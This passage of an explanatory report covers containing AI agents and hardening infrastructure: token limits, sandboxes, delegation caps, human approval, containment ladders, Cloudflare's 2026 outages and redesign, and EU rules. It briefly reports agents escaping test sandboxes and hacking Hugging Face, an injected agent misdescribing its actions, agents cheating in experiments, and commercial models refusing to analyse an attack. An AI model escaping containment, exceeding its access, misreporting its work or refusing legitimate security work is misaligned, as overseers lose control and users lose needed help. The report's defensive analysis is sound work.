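In what Thapa and colleagues call "bounded deployment", the operator combines limits on an AI system's authority, its connections and how far its mistakes can spread with a way to undo its actions.

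#### Permissions and revocation

A token that expires sooner gives a thief less time to use it. A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day token. In the Salesloft Drift breach, the intruder copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so a short lifetime would not have been enough. A limit on how much the token could read would have helped more. If a chat product normally looks up 500 customer records a day, a daily limit of 1,000 would rarely affect it but would stop anyone copying a million.

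Revoking tokens works quickly only if somebody knows which tokens exist. It also does not disable other keys the thief has already copied, as the Drift breach showed.

#### Isolation and limits on delegation

The sandbox that stopped AgentWorm has the best measured result of any containment method covered here. But the agent loses everything it saved during a session, which may be why hardly anyone seems to use the sandbox.

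Isolation can still fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents got out through an internal software server and broke into Hugging Face. An agent usually needs some outside connections to be useful, and each one it is permitted is a possible way out.

An agent that can start other agents also needs a limit on how many levels of agents can form below it. If each agent may start four more, to a depth of three, a single agent can have 84 below it (4 + 16 + 64). With a depth of one, it can have only four. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits in Anthropic's service for running agents, which also caps how many can work at once. Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own copy of the operating system's core, so a crash in one does not bring down the others on the same machine.

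#### Approval, stopping and undoing

A human can stop a harmful action if she notices the harm. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and asks its owner to approve each one. At ten seconds each, she spends 67 minutes a day approving them. Because approval is nearly always the right choice, she probably soon stops reading the requests. Thapa and colleagues list this automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions, among the ways people lose control of AI systems.

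People can review an agent's actions more carefully if it asks for approval less often. Suppose someone spends an hour approving 400 actions, but only five of them spend money, delete data or send something outside the company. She could review just those five for two minutes each and still save most of the hour. The approval screen should also show the actual payment or message, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction may misdescribe what it is doing. OpenAI's payment feature already does part of this. The worm experiments did not include human approvers, so they don't measure how many attacks approvers would catch.

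Operators can contain an agent without shutting it down. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, on which an operator can slow an agent's use of tools, then cut off its access to sensitive systems, and finally shut it down permanently. They also cite Singapore's advice to run such controls on a separate system that the agent cannot alter. The Hugging Face breach shows the need for this separation, because the agents in those tests had taken control of an internal server. Google Cloud's review of agent projects recommends grouping actions so that an operator can reverse them together. This works for database edits, but not for emails that customers have already read.

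### Cloudflare's redesign

Cloudflare (2025) announced a repair programme two weeks after its December outage and gave the programme priority over all other work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported on 1 May that the programme was complete.

In both 2025 outages, a configuration change reached nearly all of Cloudflare's network within seconds. By contrast, Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic and then its free customers, and could reverse a release automatically.

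Cloudflare now also releases most of its own configuration changes in stages. A new system called Snapstone bundles a change, releases it gradually while monitoring the network's health, and reverses it if something goes wrong. If a machine cannot read a new bot-scoring file, it keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if it has no old one. Cloudflare (2026) expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

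The company also split some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. The service that runs customers' own programs has a copy used only by free customers, who get each change first. This makes paying customers safer, partly because free customers in effect test the changes for them.

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock staff out of the tools they needed to end it. It also set up backup access routes to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using these routes in a drill on 7 April 2026.

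#### Whether later incidents test it

The unfinished redesign itself contributed to an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare tell other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. When a customer wanted a block removed, staff did it by hand, which was risky, so engineers wrote an automated task to do it instead. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion from a database, but a mistake in the request made the database return every block, and the task began deleting them all (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

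It withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, and the customers' services on those addresses became unreachable. The task worked through the list gradually, at about 22 blocks a minute, and would have needed more than three hours to finish. Engineers became involved after 17 minutes and stopped it after 50. Restoring the last blocks took more than four hours longer, because the task had also deleted the settings for about 300 of them. (The post-mortem gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the times in its own timeline add up to an hour less.)

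Cloudflare was still building a system that could have quickly restored the earlier state when the outage happened. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers this unavoidable because fixing a known risk takes time, and the risk remains until then. Tuber and Trumic also promise a circuit breaker that would stop any process from withdrawing addresses too quickly. If it had tripped at 100 address blocks, the outage would have been less than a tenth of the size.

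A less obvious fault came to light just after the programme ended. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026), the company began investigating two bot detections on 5 May because they were wrongly flagging traffic. The problem had existed since before 1 April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least five weeks. Cloudflare switched off both detections worldwide and brought them back in stages on 18 May. The error shows a limit of health monitoring, which can easily spot a crash but may miss a filter that is slightly wrong. It does not show that the new release process failed, because the error predates the end of the programme.

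The latest incidents are more encouraging. On 26 November, the dashboard where customers manage their settings failed for 2 hours and 13 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) reported that stored pages and security filters kept working. Another Cloudflare notice (2026) describes a similar failure on 1 December. In November 2025, by contrast, the dashboard and the traffic failed together. However, the notices give no cause, and the old design might also have confined these faults to the dashboard.

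No published incident has yet repeated the November fault and directly tested the new safeguards. Even seven months without a global outage would be weak evidence that they work. If such outages happened at random once a year on average, there would be a 56% chance of none in any seven-month period.

### Speed against caution

Staged release protects customers from a bad update but makes them wait for a good one. Suppose a company releases an update to its traffic filter in four stages of 15 minutes:

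| Minutes after release | Who has the update |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | The company's own staff |
| 15 to 30 | 1% of websites |
| 30 to 45 | 10% of websites |
| 45 to 60 | 50% of websites |
| From 60 | All websites |

If the update is bad and the company notices after ten minutes of customer traffic, the update has harmed 1% of websites for ten minutes. An instant release would have harmed all of them for as long. But if the update blocks a new attack, protection takes an average of 51 minutes to reach a website.

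Whether to stage a release depends on how the expected cost of outages compares with the cost of extra break-ins during the delay. Suppose the company protects a million websites, an outage costs each of them $10 a minute, and one update in 1,000 is bad. The expected outage cost per update is then $100,000 for an instant release and $1,000 for a staged one. If a successful break-in costs $50,000, staging is worthwhile as long as the delay leads to fewer than two extra break-ins per update on average.

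The case for staging is stronger if the company cannot undo its mistakes quickly. In November 2025 Cloudflare needed about three hours to get most traffic flowing again. If recovery took that long, an instant release would have an expected cost of $1.8 million, and staging would be worthwhile up to about 36 break-ins. Rushed updates also strengthen the case for staging because they are more likely to be bad.

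Delaying a routine bot-scoring file by an hour does little harm, since the old file still catches most bots, but an hour may be too long when attackers are already using a flaw. Cloudflare's firewall log shows this distinction. Most of its routine rules in August, September and early October 2026 at first recorded suspicious requests without blocking them, while new rules in the five emergency releases of that period blocked from the start. Cloudflare was more cautious with its emergency rules for Java in November.

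Caution can prevent harms other than outages. During the React emergency of December 2025, Cloudflare tried to make its firewall read up to 1 MB of each request for all customers. It later restored the old limit because the change had caused a surge in false positives, in which the firewall worked as designed but blocked legitimate visitors.

Hurried repairs may also have contributed to the outages of November 2026. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers this. The explanation would then apply to at least one bank as well as the NSA, but the account is second-hand and does not identify which outages the executives meant.

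### Safeguards that add complexity

Every safeguard is also another component that can fail, as the February outage showed. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional disaster in 2028 that starts with a minor bug at a large internet provider. Companies' AI agents automatically rent servers from other clouds, whose own agents mistake the surge in demand for an attack and lock out new customers. Firms that switch to their own servers then use so much electricity that power companies' agents impose blackouts.

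Each step in the story is a protective measure that works as its owner intended. The first step resembles the overload in the mathematical models, where everyone's backup plan relies on the same spare capacity, but the story is not evidence that these events will happen.

Redundancy can still be worth the complexity it adds. Suppose a service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and its owner adds a backup with an automatic switch. The backup always works, but the switch fails to activate it in one outage out of ten, and faults in the switch take the service down for another 0.1% of the time. Total downtime still falls to 0.15%, or about 13 hours a year. The backup would stop reducing downtime only if faults in the switch caused about 39 hours of downtime a year.

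The calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else, which the essay's scenario describes. A company can reduce the danger by reserving capacity with its backup supplier, so that the supplier expects the traffic, and by moving its customers over gradually.

### AI as a defence

AI may also shorten failures by detecting them sooner and helping to repair them. In the February outage, stopping the faulty task after ten minutes instead of 50 would have reduced the number of withdrawn address blocks from 1,100 to about 220.

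The measured results are strongest for finding faults. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models have raised the number of real flaws people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. OpenAI's automated run on Linux found hundreds of flaws cheaply, and the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat.

None of these results measures how quickly a service recovers. A person still has to check each patch, as in the PHP case, and rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it.

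Cloudflare now has AI models check all its code against a set of internal rules. One rule bans a command that crashes a program when something unexpected happens, which is how the bot filter failed in November 2025. Cloudflare believes these rules would have blocked the faulty code behind both of that year's outages before release, but it gives no figures for how many faults the models have caught or missed.

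An AI reviewer that checks all of a company's code is also a shared dependency. If it misses one kind of mistake, that mistake can get through anywhere in the company's code and in the code of other companies that use the same model. The tests of correlated errors suggest that this risk is realistic, particularly when one model writes the code and a similar one reviews it.

The risk is smaller when AI adds to older checks instead of replacing them. At Cloudflare, a warning from the AI reviewer leads to an extra review by a person. An ordinary program could enforce a ban on a single command without depending on an AI provider. The risk grows if managers see few warnings and decide they need fewer human reviewers.

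AI defences can also be unavailable when needed, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it. Security teams that rely on AI therefore need a fallback as much as banks do.

### Reporting, exercises and supervision

A company that protects itself has little reason to protect everyone who depends on it, and it cannot see whether its backup plan conflicts with anyone else's. Public measures are meant to fill these gaps, but only some of them are already law:

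| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Financial firms in the EU report major technology incidents and test their defences (DORA) | In force since January 2025 |
| Providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models report serious incidents (EU AI Act) | In force since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Makers of digital products report flaws that attackers are exploiting (EU Cyber Resilience Act) | In force since September 2026 |
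| People can oversee high-risk AI systems and stop them (EU AI Act, Article 14) | Adopted, but the Commission proposed in 2025 to delay it |
| Staged disclosure of flaws found by AI | Proposal from OpenAI |
| A universal identity system for AI agents | Proposal |

#### Incident reports

Under DORA, a bank must send its regulator a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it. A regulator who receives such notices from 20 banks in one morning can look for a shared supplier while the outage is still going on, which no bank could do alone.

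The rules for AI providers are less suited to finding shared failures. They cover serious harm, so an outage like those of 3 September 2026 might not count. If Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all reported the causes of their outages and their suppliers to one authority, that authority could have determined whether the outages were connected without publishing anyone's contracts. Reports of near misses would be even more useful, because there are few large failures to learn from, but companies have reason to fear being penalized for them.

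#### Stress tests and exercises

In 2024, the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would respond to and recover from a cyberattack that damaged the databases of their main systems. Of these banks, 28 carried out an actual recovery test.

A regulator could run a similar test for AI by asking every bank what it would do if the largest model provider were down for two days, then adding up the answers. If 40 banks all plan to move to the same second provider, and that provider has capacity for only ten, most of the plans would fail even though each looks sound on its own. The regulator could find this problem on paper, but would need a live exercise to find out whether the standby systems work.

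Agents also need testing together. The essay on Schneier's website suggests that AI companies should publish the results of tests in which different models interact, and that governments might have to require this because the companies may not want to share data. In a non-binding expert consensus report, Bengio and colleagues similarly recommend testing groups of agents even if each agent has passed its own tests.

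#### Suppliers and disclosure

When supervisors inspect critical suppliers, they could ask, for example, whether the suppliers roll out configuration changes in stages. These inspections do not yet cover specialist AI developers, because none is on the EU or UK list of critical suppliers.

The duty to report exploited flaws has a similar gap. A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product. Such a rule would not have applied during the two months when PHP's maintainers kept flaws in PHP secret, because nobody knew of any attacks. The people who find a flaw still largely decide how to share information about it before anyone exploits it.

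#### The EU's powers over AI models

The European Commission has had its strongest powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

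The escapes happened during testing, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act against a company whose released model caused a breach, but not if an unreleased model did the same damage during a test.
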